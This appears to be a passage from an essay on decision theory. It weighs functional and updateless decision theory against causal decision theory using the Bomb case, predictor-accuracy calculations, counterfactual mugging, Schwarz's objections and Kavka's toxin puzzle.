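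This result depends on the blackmailer being extremely accurate. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability R, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. Those who would pay lose R × $1,000 on average, and those who would refuse lose (1 − R) × $1,000,000, because she sometimes starts the program by mistake. Refusing is the better policy only if R is above about 0.999. At 99 per cent accuracy, as in the other examples, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990, so an FDT agent pays.

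MacAskill's Bomb case, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, can be read as having the same structure, with a much more accurate predictor and a much worse penalty. You must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a live bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. The right-hand box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice. If she expected you to take the right-hand box, she put a bomb in the left-hand one, and otherwise she left both empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take the right-hand box. You are happy, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

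According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. If your procedure gave the answer "left", it would also have given that answer in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. Causal and evidential agents both pay the $100 and live. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation is worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. He adds a general principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. He would apply a similar principle to someone who is almost certain, so replying that nobody is ever completely certain of anything does not help.

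His description leaves out what the simulated you saw. If she saw no bomb, she took the left-hand box, as anybody would, and the real bomb is there because the predictor made a very rare mistake. The best policy is then to take the left-hand box if it is empty and the right-hand box if there is a bomb in the left. An updateless agent would therefore pay the $100 and live, so the case is no objection to updateless agents.

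The case works as an objection if the simulated you saw the bomb and read the note. The prediction then depends on what you would do in exactly the position you are in now. Someone who would take the left-hand box here almost never finds a bomb, whereas someone who would take the right-hand one almost always does, and pays $100. If L is the value of your life in dollars, the two policies cost

- left, even with a bomb in it: (1 − R) × L
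- right, if there is a bomb on the left: R × 100

With MacAskill's predictor, the first policy is cheaper unless you value your life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, the policy is cheaper only if you value your life at less than $9,900. FDT recommends burning only because the story makes the predictor so reliable, and an agent who follows FDT would almost certainly never face that choice.

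Defenders of FDT compare the person who burns to a gambler who has lost an excellent bet. They argue that the odds were a trillion trillion to one in her favour, so it is unfair to judge the bet by the one case in which it failed. But a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, whereas the person in front of the bomb knows that the bet has failed and can still avoid burning by paying $100.

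If the simulation saw the same bomb, you might wonder whether you are the simulation, in which case choosing the left-hand box would save the real you $100. As in Newcomb's problem, this possibility gives someone who cares only about herself no reason to choose that box. Updateless reasoning in Dai's form assigns value to whole histories of the world without identifying anyone in them as "me", so it cannot represent this kind of selfishness. MacAskill could also stipulate that you know you are real.

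### The best policy and the best act

The following table compares how much better the recommended policy looks in advance with what it costs to follow it now.

| Situation | What the best policy prescribes | Its advantage beforehand | Its cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| You see a full transparent box | Leave the $1,000 | $979,010 | $1,000 |
| You have reached the city | Pay the driver | $979,010 | $1,000 |
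| Omega's coin has landed tails | Pay Omega | $4,950 | $100 |
| The simulated you saw the bomb too | Take the left-hand box | About $100 | Your life, less $100 |

A causal theorist can accept every figure in the table. She can use the third column to say which policy it would have been best to have, and the fourth to say what to do now. She disagrees with an updateless agent about whether the best policy to have had also determines what to do now. In the first three rows, the advantage of the policy is much larger than the loss, which may be why following it seems reasonable to many people. In MacAskill's case, the loss is much larger than the advantage, and the policy is still the better one to have only because the loss is so unlikely.

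Schwarz thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. He proposes comparing decision theories over a wide range of problems, regardless of how they arose, and says that selfish causal agents usually do better by this standard. For instance, someone in front of a full transparent box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But this standard fully counts how well a causal agent would do in front of a full box, although she hardly ever sees one. The rival standard, average winnings over a lifetime, counts all the good situations that an FDT agent's policy brings about, but these don't help an agent who is facing a bomb.

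Schwarz also finds it odd how FDT evaluates refusing to pay a blackmailer. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, FDT judges refusal entirely by a scenario in which there is no blackmail, and so nothing to refuse. One of his readers uses this to defend FDT, arguing that an FDT agent can never receive a threat from a perfect predictor, so it is pointless to complain that she would handle it badly. Schwarz answers that he always had fallible predictors in mind, and that some FDT agents do receive threats from these and suffer for refusing.

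Another defender says that if you refuse to pay, you are probably only a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He seems right unless the blackmailer runs conscious simulations.

Unlike the person in front of the bomb, the hitchhiker can still make a resolution when the driver examines her in the desert. A causal agent has every reason to resolve then to pay later, if the resolution will last. But a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* compares problems like these to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill for a day. At midnight you know that you will have the money before it is time to drink, and will then have no reason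 to drink. It is hard to see how you could form the intention unless you are someone who carries out a resolution after the reason for making it has gone.
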